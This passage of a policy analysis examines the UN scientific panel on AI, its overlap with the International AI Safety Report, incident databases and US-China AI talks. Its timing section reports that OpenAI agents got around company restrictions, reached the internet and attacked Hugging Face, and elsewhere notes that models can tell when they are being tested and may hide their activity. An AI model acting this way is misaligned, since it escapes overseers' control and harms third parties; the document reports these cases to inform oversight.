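This filtering takes time, and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. The delay creates the evidence dilemma that the Panel describes, citing the Report. Governments can act now on weak evidence and risk making the wrong rule, or wait until it may be too late to change the outcome.

The Panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The second Global Dialogue will meet about ten months after the preliminary report. If the trend continues, the systems on sale by then will handle tasks about three to six times as long as those the Panel described.

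Waiting is most dangerous when a decision cannot be reversed. Suppose that six months after a model's release, researchers show that it helps people write malware. The developer can restrict or withdraw the model if it is proprietary, but if the weights were released, other people have copies that nobody can recall. Governments therefore have a stronger case for acting on incomplete evidence before an open-weight release than before a proprietary one.

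But early evidence can mislead. The Panel describes a study in which students who practised mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot scored 48% better in practice than students without AI, but did worse in a later assessment of what they had learned. A tutoring system that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to learning. An education ministry that looked only at the practice scores might have bought the ordinary chatbot for every classroom.

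More evidence may never produce one answer that holds for all countries, however long governments wait. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as a sign that the same technology has different effects in different institutions.

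The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". One of its suggestions is to keep measuring systems after release, using incident reports, users' self-reports and anonymised usage data. A government could then make a provisional decision and revise it as results came in. However, companies have no common standard for analysing such data while protecting privacy, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know what people do with their copies.

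### The summer of 2026 as a test of timing

The incident that began at OpenAI in May 2026 shows how long each step can take. The day counts in the table start from 26 May, by which time OpenAI's team had noticed that agents had reached the internet. OpenAI later reported that the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July.

| Date | What happened | Days since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May 2026 | A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' activity; the company did not make it public | 0 |
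| 1 July | The Panel published its preliminary report | 36 |
| 6–7 July | The Global Dialogue met in Geneva | 41–42 |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | 51 |
| Later in July | OpenAI said that its models were responsible | About 55–60 |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report; METR and Redwood Research published theirs | 92 |
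| 21 September | The Panel published its thematic brief | 118 |
| May 2027 | The second Global Dialogue is due to discuss the Panel's next annual report | At least 340 |

The Panel warned in its July report that people might lose control of AI agents. By then, a company had seen real agents get around its restrictions, but the Panel could not mention this and the governments in Geneva could not discuss it.

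In mid-July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have explained the whole incident. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in before it knew whose system it was. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to take responsibility. For about a month, most of what the public knew came from the two companies. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that talk of AI "going rogue" drew attention away from the company's own mistakes. Outsiders could not properly judge that complaint until they had an independent account.

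Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, observed that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' own reasoning. The omission matters because the Panel's gravest concern was that agents may adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. A model's written reasoning is some of the most direct evidence of this, although the Panel warns that it may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. METR's account also had weaknesses, because the investigators had little time and limited access. Jackson and Ford found those limits more frightening than the details of the attack.

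The summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists no safety institute among its sources, although the wider research it mentions may include work by some. The brief's central evidence therefore seems to have gone straight from companies and private investigators to publication, without the usual government test.

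### Whether briefs and incident databases close the gap

The Panel issued a brief, which gave governments its assessment at least seven months before the next Global Dialogue. The brief came out 26 days after the detailed reports, which is quick for a part-time panel. But those reports came out 92 days after OpenAI's team noticed the agents, so even producing the brief overnight would have cut the total delay of 118 days by less than a quarter.

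If the Panel had published something in July, when the companies made their first statements, governments would have had it two months earlier, but without METR's findings or OpenAI's full report. A full assessment at that point would have depended too heavily on the companies, but a short notice on what was known and what the Panel would look into might have been worthwhile.

Incident databases help because, as the Panel's brief points out, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Suppose ten companies each see an agent hide its activity once in a year. Each might dismiss its own case as a fluke, but anyone who saw all ten reports would start looking for a common cause. In its preliminary report, the Panel mentions databases kept by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and notes that other high-risk industries have similar systems.

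The OECD's database gathers incidents largely from news reports, so it is useful for counting and comparing public incidents but cannot give early warning of incidents a company has kept private. It could not have included the events of May until the press learned of them. It is also likely to miss incidents in countries with few technology reporters, which are often those the Panel already has the least evidence about.

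Mandatory reporting would bring in more information. In the European Union, for instance, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents. Much depends on what counts as an incident. Thurnherr asks how much financial or physical damage a definition should require, and what it means for an AI system to cause an incident. If the definition required serious harm, OpenAI might not have had to report what its team saw in May, even though an early report would have been valuable.

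Aviation has dealt with this by collecting reports of near misses as well as accidents. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations if they report promptly. Because NASA is not the regulator, pilots have less reason to fear that a report will be used against them. AI companies could similarly report near misses to a body that neither regulates nor competes with them. That body could publish how many near misses were reported and their common causes, and the Panel could cite both.

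### Whether the Panel should see confidential evidence

Faster publication will not give the Panel evidence that companies and institutes never intend to publish. The Panel could ask to read such evidence under a promise of confidentiality, as some institutes do.

The argument for letting the Panel read companies' unpublished findings is that it would make fewer mistakes. Without them, it might describe a safeguard as promising when several companies privately know that it fails. Members could find out how many failed tests went unreported when a success was published, or that a danger they considered theoretical had already occurred. Even if they could not publish what they read, they would know which subjects most needed a brief.

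If the Panel relied on secret evidence, readers could not check its findings. Private briefings from industry have the same problem. The Panel has to persuade governments that distrust one another and, in some cases, the companies. A government that disliked a finding based on secret evidence would have an easy excuse to ignore it.

The Panel would see only what companies and institutes offered, so a company could show it the reassuring results and withhold the rest. Supporters of confidential access might reply that most governments take the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusions seriously even though it keeps much of what its inspectors learn confidential. But the agency has legal rights to inspect nuclear sites, and the Panel would have no similar rights.

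Confidentiality could also limit what members say. If they learned of a serious danger in confidence, they might have to sign a report they knew was too optimistic. Members who often speak publicly in their own name, as Bengio does, would have to be careful about what they said in public as well.

Confidential access would probably not have helped in June 2026. OpenAI could not have briefed the Panel on the significance of something it had apparently not yet recognised. Finding it would have required the right to search the company's records, a much larger power than permission to read what the company sends.

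Because of these objections, the Panel should not base a published finding on evidence its readers cannot check, but its members could still look at such evidence. One workable rule would let confidential evidence lower the Panel's confidence in a public claim but never raise it, so a company would gain nothing by privately assuring the Panel that its model was safe. Suppose published tests suggest that a type of filter stops 95% of attacks, but two companies tell the Panel privately that their versions stop only 70%. The Panel could say that unpublished results had reduced its confidence in the published figure, and ask the companies to release those results.

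A company could still abuse this rule by supplying alarming results about a safeguard that its rivals use. The Panel would need an independent check before relying on such results, and it has no staff to do one, though safety institutes often have them. An institute could examine the confidential material and publish a short statement of what it checked, how, and what it found, which the Panel could then cite. Readers would still have to trust the institute on the details, but they would know which institute had done the check, and another institute with access could repeat it. The Panel would also not have to store companies' secrets, so this is probably the better arrangement to try first.

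## When assessments duplicate each other and when they confirm each other

When another institute repeats a test and gets the same result, there is more reason to believe it. Agreement between two assessments is harder to interpret, because both groups of scientists may simply have read the same papers. The Panel and the Report do the same kind of work, and Yoshua Bengio leads both. A government that gets a warning about AI agents from each of them needs to know whether the two warnings are independent.

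### Duplication, overlap and confirmation

A body duplicates another's work when it repeats that work without adding independent evidence, a new audience or a new question. Two bodies that write about the same subject only overlap, which is often harmless. For example, one might ask whether AI helps doctors find tumours and another what it costs hospitals, and a health minister could use both answers. Two bodies can independently confirm a finding only if they answer the same question in ways that could have gone wrong separately.

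The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that assurance of AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. It gives the Report by Bengio's team, which covers voluntary risk management, as its source for that passage. The Panel therefore added no independent evidence, and the finding's appearance in both publications is no reason to be more confident in it. Repeating the finding was still worthwhile because the Panel took it to all 193 UN member states, most of which had no part in the Report.

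### What a second assessment costs and what it adds

The most obvious problem with duplication is that it takes up experts' time. If half the members attended each of the Panel's about 60 online meetings, and each meeting lasted two hours, they would have spent 2,400 hours in meetings. That is more than a year of full-time work for one person, not counting time spent writing. Some of these people also work on the Report.

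Two reports can also seem to conflict. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In July the Panel wrote that over a billion people use conversational AI weekly. The figures are compatible, since the first is a minimum and five months had passed, but an official who saw only the numbers might conclude that the scientists disagreed. The Panel notes that no company publishes a comparable count across platforms, so neither figure can be very exact.

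A more serious problem is that governments can choose the report they like. Suppose any one report has a 10% chance of being much too reassuring about some risk. With five independent reports, the chance that at least one is too reassuring rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and a government that wants to do nothing will cite that one. Independence makes extra reports useful, but it also gives governments more to choose from. The best protection is for the groups to explain publicly why their reports differ.

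However, a second group can catch the first group's mistakes. The Panel's executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. According to its chapter on the economy, roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary omitted the country and changed the year. Another group that checked the original study would notice this, but a group that copied the summary would spread the error. If two groups each have a 20% chance of missing a mistake and work independently, both will miss it only 4% of the time, compared with 20% if one copies the other.

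A second assessment can also reach people the first did not. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its summary in all six official UN languages, though the full report is available only in English and French.

### The history of the Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, other governments backed a British plan for a report on the science of advanced AI, and the UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it. The Report appeared in interim form at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The second edition followed in February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

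Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the interim version of the Report achieved a great deal in a short time but had limits. It covered only the risks of the most advanced systems, a few dozen mostly wealthy countries took part, and Britain alone had set the procedures. Ireland's representative recorded a dissent, complaining that the general tone was "excessively negative". Under the procedures, contributors try to reach consensus, and the Report may note dissenting views where they can't.

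The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition was narrowed to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. Bengio wrote in his foreword that this would help the Report complement other efforts, including the Panel. The two projects had therefore started to divide up the subjects before they shared a leader, since this edition came out about a month before the Panel first met and elected Bengio co-chair.

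The division is only partial, since the Report still has chapters on cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy, which the Panel also covers. But the Panel's work now has much more on AI's energy use and its effects on children than the Report does.

Britain agreed to provide the Report's secretariat only until governments could settle on a long-term international home. In February 2026 the secretariat still consisted of nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and the British state owned the copyright. The Report has wide support, with nominees from 29 countries (though not the United States), the EU, the OECD and the UN, but its future still depends largely on Britain's willingness to keep hosting the secretariat.

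### How the two differ

| | The Panel | The Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |
| Who writes it | 40 members from 37 countries, with drafting help from UN staff | A team of more than 30, led by the chair |
| Appointment | The General Assembly appoints members for three years, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Britain commissioned the chair; governments and international organisations nominate advisers |
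| Review | Members agree on the text among themselves; the UN does not review or approve findings | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior researchers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups comment on drafts |
| Disagreement | Broad consensus; no member has to endorse every point | Seeks consensus but can record dissent |
| Timing | Annual report for the Global Dialogue, plus thematic briefs | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between |

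The Report goes through far more outside review. Its reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In describing how it prepared its preliminary report, the Panel mentions only its own meetings and says it will consult outside experts later. If the Panel misread a study, there may have been no outsider to point out the error before publication.

The Panel draws its authors from more of the world than the Report does. It has eight members from African countries, while three African governments nominated advisers to the Report. Of the 37 countries with a member on the Panel, 17 have no adviser of their own on the Report, although the EU's nominee may represent a few of them. Panel members, including those from Burkina Faso and Uganda, help decide the findings, while the Report's nominated advisers give technical feedback on a text that others write.

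The Report's writing team is about the size of the Panel. AAP's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, credits over 100 independent experts as the Report's authors, but most of them advised or reviewed.

### How closely the two are linked

At least four of the Panel's 40 members, including Bengio, have also worked on the Report. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 91 co-authors, including Balaraman Ravindran, the Panel's Indian member. Two other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers for that edition. Four members are too few to decide the Panel's conclusions, but Bengio presumably has more influence on each text than an ordinary member does.

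The Panel also used the Report as a source. It cites it for at least four claims:

- AI capabilities are still improving in important areas, thanks to new training methods and to giving models more computing power while they work out an answer.
- Several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, earlier than many experts had expected.
- Society has to rely on developers' goodwill for much of its assurance that AI is safe.
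- AI systems can behave in ways that diverge from human goals and values.

The Panel repeated the Report's conclusion on these points, so a government should count it only once. The reference list makes this harder because the Panel listed the same edition twice under different numbers. Anyone who checks only the numbers will think two publications support these claims.

For many other claims that appear in both assessments, the Panel cited the original research. For example, both warn that models can tell when someone is testing them, and the Panel cites a 2025 study for this. This is better than citing the Report, because the Panel's members could have read the study and judged it weak. It is still not fully independent, because an error in the study would affect every assessment that relied on it.

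The Panel's September brief on AI agents is a harder case. Loss of control has its own chapter in the Report and is close to Bengio's research, so the Panel could have chosen a first topic with much less overlap. However, the brief analysed events from May to July 2026, which the Report could not have covered in February. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The brief therefore used new evidence to address a new question about a subject the Report had already covered.

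A new update to the Report on the same incident would nearly duplicate existing work if it used the same disclosures and the same METR investigation. It would add something if it drew on the logs that METR could not see, or on information from reviewers at other companies about whether their own agents behaved similarly.

### How much two related assessments are worth

A simple formula shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of an additional assessment. Suppose n assessments estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always identical.

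The average of the n estimates has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were unrelated, the average of k assessments would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent assessments that would be as accurate as the n related ones:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Two assessments with r = 0.8 are equivalent to 2/1.8, or 1.11, independent ones, so the second report adds about a ninth as much as an independent report would. With r = 0.2, they are equivalent to 2/1.2, or 1.67. If each report's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of the two will typically be off by about 9.5 points in the first case and 7.7 in the second.

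These values of r are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the correlation between the Panel's errors and the Report's. Measuring it would require many questions that both had answered numerically and whose true answers later became known. Much of what they publish is not numerical and so cannot be averaged. The formula also assumes that the two are equally accurate, which may not be true.

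The quantity r measures shared errors, not agreement. Two excellent reports will agree on almost everything because both are right, and this does not make the second one worthless. Its value is in doubt when a reader cannot tell whether the reports agree because they are right or because they relied on the same source.

The correlation probably varies by subject. Both groups depend on the companies and on a few organisations, such as METR and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, for information about what frontier models can do. A mistake by one of these could easily end up in both reports. Economists have more data of their own on jobs, so two groups could more easily reach separate conclusions. The Panel may be the only one of the two with much to offer on minority languages or AI toys, which would leave governments with just one assessment. So the two groups' assessments may well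 be least independent on the dangers that concern governments most.

The formula also shows that adding more reports of the same kind achieves little. With r = 0.8, a third assessment raises the effective number from 1.11 to 1.15, and no number of further assessments could raise it above 1/r, or 1.25. Reducing the correlation between the existing two from 0.8 to 0.2 would raise it to 1.67. Governments that want greater certainty should therefore spend money on making the existing assessments more independent before they commission another. For example, where the Panel and the Report cover the same subject, the Panel could ask members who had no part in the Report to draft its passage before reading the Report's chapter.

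### Whether the Panel fills a gap

UN officials and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have made stronger and weaker claims about the Panel's novelty. The Panel's FAQ makes the strongest claim, that no existing body fills the same gap. A press release from the United Nations (2026) called the Panel's preliminary report, published in July, the "first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The preliminary report itself claims only that the Panel is the sole standing UN mechanism with a mandate to assess AI regularly. Five months before it was published, Bengio had called the Report the most rigorous assessment of AI capabilities and risks available. The Report may be the most rigorous assessment and the Panel's may be the first global one, but they cannot both be the only one filling the same gap.

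On the risks of frontier AI, the Report is enough to refute the strongest claim, because governments have already had two full editions to read. The Panel could fairly reply that the Report has no permanent mandate, but that affects only future editions.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 mostly wealthy members, had been studying AI's opportunities for years before the Panel existed. Its AI Policy Observatory collects national strategies and data from many countries, and it is building an index to compare countries' research, investment, talent and use of AI. It has also absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, in which experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society study AI issues. Pouget and colleagues counted 28 countries and the EU in that partnership in 2024.

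The OECD does not appear to see the Panel as a rival. In a guide for readers, the OECD lists four of its contributions that the Panel's preliminary report mentions: the index, the incident database, the policy observatory and the partnership. It also sent advice to the UN group that proposed the Panel, and to the UN on the themes of the first Global Dialogue. The OECD mostly collects data that the Panel then interprets, which is a sensible division of work.

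This gives the Panel and the Report another source in common. The Report's 2026 edition used new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for its scenarios of how AI might develop. If the OECD had made a bad assumption about growth in computing power, that assumption could have misled the Report's writers and, later, Panel members who relied on their work.

Neither the OECD nor the Report offers a group of experts appointed by the General Assembly who report to a forum open to every country. A minister in Senegal has less reason to trust a report that Britain commissioned, or one from an organisation that her country cannot easily join, than one that a Senegalese scientist helped write. The Panel therefore mainly fills a gap in representation. A more accurate claim would be that no other body assesses both the benefits and the risks of AI on behalf of all UN member states.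 That claim is more modest, but it would explain why the Panel may usefully repeat things that OECD members already know.

### The 2024 proposal for two separate tracks

Before the UN had decided what kind of panel to create, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and an AI governance group at Oxford's Martin School held a workshop on how to divide the work. Pouget and colleagues set out the resulting proposal in August 2024. (Two of the 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, are in the writing group for the Report's 2026 edition, so they have some interest in its survival.)

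They argued that no single organisation could do everything governments wanted. If governments help write a report, they are more likely to accept it, but they slow it down and may weaken the findings. A report on every aspect of AI interests more countries but is harder to keep up to date. Peer-reviewed research is more reliable, but companies hold much of the newest information and do not publish it in journals.

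They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with deep involvement from governments, modeled on the work of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, as a successor to the British-led report.

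| What the 2024 paper proposed | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments help to write the UN report | 40 experts write it, and no government approves it |
| The UN report appears once every few years | It appears every year, with thematic briefs in between |
| The UN covers benefits as well as risks | It does |
| Independent scientists keep publishing a yearly report on advanced AI | They do, and they narrowed its scope in 2026 |
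| The independent report gets a permanent international host | Britain and Mila were still running the secretariat in February 2026 |
| The two organisations agree formally on how to cooperate | They share a leader and some advisers, but neither has announced a formal agreement |

The largest departure is in the role of governments. The UN chose a model closer to its Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, whose scientists report to the General Assembly without needing governments to approve their findings. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well. It works for radiation partly because the science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions, and neither condition holds for AI.

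As a result, the UN now has a panel of independent scientists who publish at least once a year and write partly about frontier risks, which is roughly what the paper had proposed that another body do. The two bodies duplicate each other more than they would have under the proposal, but the UN's arrangement is much faster. An IPCC-style panel that began work in 2026 and took as long as the IPCC would finish its first report between 2031 and 2033. The actual Panel assessed the attack on Hugging Face within weeks of the detailed investigations. Because AI changes so quickly, the faster arrangement was probably the right one, even with some repetition.

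The paper was right about both the need for coordination and its dangers. If the two groups felt pressure to harmonise their findings, each would lose some of its independence, and a delay at the UN could hold up the independent Report. It also advised the UN not to rely on the Report as its only source on advanced AI, because countries with no part in it might reject the result. The Panel has followed this advice so far. Only two of its 386 references are to the Report, and one of those is a duplicate.

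### The future of the Report

Governments could close the Report and leave its subject to the Panel. This would save writers, reviewers and government nominees time, and officials would have only one text to read. If r is about 0.8, governments would lose the equivalent of only a ninth of an independent assessment. Pouget and colleagues concede that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

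But without the Report, governments would also lose its extensive outside review, which the Panel does not yet have. They would lose some coverage too, because the Report has a full chapter on biological and chemical risks, whereas the Panel considers chemical and biological misuse outside its mandate where it concerns the military. And they would have no alternative if a dispute at the UN or a shortage of donations delayed the Panel's work. Keeping the Report is therefore the better choice, provided its sponsors make it more independent of the Panel.

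Appointing a different chair for either the Report or the Panel would be an easy first step. The present arrangement helps Bengio prevent duplicate work, because he knows what each group is working on. However, the Report's team planned its narrower scope before he had a position on the Panel, so cooperation does not seem to require a shared leader. The UN could also keep its nominee among the Report's advisers to preserve a regular channel between the two.

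Finding a permanent host will be harder. Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates. They rated the Network of safety institutes strong at withstanding political disputes but weak on global membership, and China still does not belong to it. They considered the OECD the most competent, with a long record of yearly expert reports, though many countries see it as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, did best on independence and inclusiveness, but it often raises money project by project.

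The Council looks like the best choice if several governments will promise to fund it for, say, five years. It would offer the most independence from both the UN and the British government, and Chinese scientists could take part on equal terms. Without that money the OECD would be safer, because a well-connected report that appears on time is more useful than an independent one whose funding runs out. In either case Britain should keep the secretariat going until the new host has published its own edition.

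## The bodies that act on scientific findings

Neither the Panel nor the Report can ban a model, fine a company or set a limit that developers must respect. Governments and regulators make those decisions, and most of them are free to ignore both assessments.

### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Suppose scientists find that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 2,000. Governments that accept this figure can still respond differently. A country with plenty of doctors might ban the chatbot, while a country with one doctor for every 20,000 people might allow it because many patients there would otherwise get no advice. Specialists call the scientists' work risk assessment and the governments' choice risk management.

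There are good reasons to have different people assess the evidence and choose the policy. Officials who have already chosen a policy may press scientists for a finding that supports it, and scientists with strong views may present them as facts. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies in Geneva because they thought this would politicise the evidence. But scientists who work without a decision in mind may answer questions that no policymaker needs answered, or give answers that no policymaker can use.

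### How a sweetener got its standard

Food safety has worked this way for decades. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of scientists convened by two UN agencies, has assessed additives since 1956. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, whose members are 188 countries and the EU, sets international food standards. A Codex committee of government delegates lists the additives it most needs advice on, and JECFA assesses them.

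JECFA first looked at steviol glycosides, sweeteners from the leaves of the stevia plant, in 1998 and found too little data. By 2004 it had a two-year study in which rats ate the equivalent of 383 milligrams of steviol per kilogram of body weight every day without harm. Toxicologists normally divide such a dose by 100 to allow for differences between rats and people and between one person and another. JECFA divided it by 200 because it still wanted to know how the sweeteners affected blood pressure and blood sugar in people. That gave a temporary safe intake of about 2 milligrams per kilogram a day. Companies that hoped to sell the sweeteners paid for some of the missing studies, and in 2008 JECFA dropped the extra factor of two and raised the safe intake to 4 milligrams.

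Codex delegates still had to decide how much of the sweeteners manufacturers could add to each kind of food. In 2011 they allowed 200 milligrams per kilogram in flavoured drinks. At that level, a 60-kilogram adult reaches the safe daily intake by drinking 1.2 litres, and a 15-kilogram child by drinking 0.3 litres. The EU's food safety authority had arrived at the same safe intake as JECFA, but later that year the EU allowed only 80 milligrams per litre, which lets the child drink 0.75 litres. The Codex limit leaves more of the responsibility for staying within the safe intake to parents and manufacturers.

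Codex standards are voluntary, but they have some legal weight. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country that follows Codex standards is presumed to meet its trade obligations on food safety, while a country that wants stricter standards has to justify them scientifically.

Politics still affects decisions under this arrangement. In 2004 JECFA set a safe intake for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The EU and China, among others, opposed a standard, and Codex adopted one only in 2012, by 69 votes to 67. The EU still bans the drug. But delegates who opposed the standard could vote against it without having to change JECFA's finding, so the finding stood.

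The Panel has no equivalent of Codex. No standing committee of governments prepares questions for it, and no trade rule gives its findings any force. Regulators can calculate a limit from a safe daily intake, but not from most of the Panel's findings, such as the statement that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities.

Governments also could not simply copy the food system, because it is too slow. Codex took three years to turn JECFA's final figure into a standard. In three years, the software tasks that AI agents can complete would become about 35 times as long, even at the slower of the growth rates the Panel cites.

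### The Global Dialogue in Geneva and New York

The Global Dialogue comes closest to being the body the Panel works for, since the General Assembly created both in one resolution. More than 3,000 people attended the Geneva meeting on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Delegates had five days to read the Panel's report before the meeting. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a one-hour plenary session on the report on the first morning.

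The reception depended on what each government already wanted. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, one speaker cited the Panel's figure of 118 countries left out of the main discussions to argue that common rules should not assume everyone has good connections and computing power. That figure originally came from the UN, so the Panel's contribution was to give it scientific backing.

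In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. The Panel's central warning to governments was about safety, although their main request was for capacity-building. However, the Panel had also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and a government seeking money for training could use that finding straight away.

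The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* outlines the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Countries remain divided in computing power, data and skills.
- Governments should protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
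- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

Most delegates could have agreed to all four before the Panel existed. The outline mentions neither the Panel nor its warning about safeguards. But the summary gives the co-chairs' impression of the discussion, so it does not show how many ministers later changed something because of the report.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs on 16 October 2026. Before the Geneva meeting, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue follow a roadmap that put its priorities in sequence and set out a process for delivering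 them. A roadmap would also help the Panel, because its members would know which decisions were coming and when.

The Dialogue may not meet a third time. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that its mandate covers only one more session, whereas the Panel's members have three-year terms. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, the Panel could publish its 2028 report with no Dialogue to present it to. The Assembly's 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact would be a natural time to decide. Even without the Dialogue, the Panel would keep some audience at the UN, because its co-chairs have also answered member states' questions at the General Assembly.

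### The AI summits and other gatherings

The summits that began at Bletchley Park are not based on a treaty, and each host chooses the agenda. This makes them unpredictable but also allows quick action. Both the Report and the companies' Seoul commitments came out of this series, and the Panel's findings could inform similar commitments if a host wanted them to.

At the fourth main summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It will be the first since the Panel began work, so nobody yet knows whether a host will give the Panel's report the place that the Report has had.

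The G7 leaders invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch at their June summit in Évian, France, and discussed incident sharing, among other things. The G7 had updated its own questionnaire, the Hiroshima reporting framework, in May, but Tanner and colleagues found no mention of it in the leaders' texts. The leaders could likewise overlook a UN report.

In Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China first proposed in 2025. The participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarised were doubtful about it. They saw no Western signatories and few African ones, and one description of it was "more of an optics exercise". The organisation might still help members build AI capacity, and the Panel's findings could easily reach it because Chinese scientists sit on the Panel. Guterres's call for comparable assessments, at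 the Barbados summit in November, does not bind any government.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. If they acted together on a finding about frontier models, they could probably achieve more than all other governments combined.

President Trump and President Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. They developed it further in Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November. China's account of the talks, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also mentions a November round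 and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out US aims on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Network of safety institutes, which does not include China, does similar work.

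Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that the agreement covers major operations. The second version is narrower, because an army makes thousands of decisions that are not about major operations. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention weapons.

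The Chinese side also reported a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither government appears to have published shared testing methods or said what would trigger the incident channel. The Panel could not have helped with the military agreement, which is outside its mandate.

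The panel could help with the AI incident channel that the US and China are planning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. He suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

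The choice of threshold would decide which incidents require a warning. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the United States would have had to warn China under Triolo's threshold but perhaps not under Chan's. The Panel's brief already analyses an incident of this kind and defines loss of control. Diplomats could start from that text, and China might find its definition easier to accept than one written by the United States. But the US government voted against the Panel and may not want to cite it.

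### The European Union's panel and its AI Office

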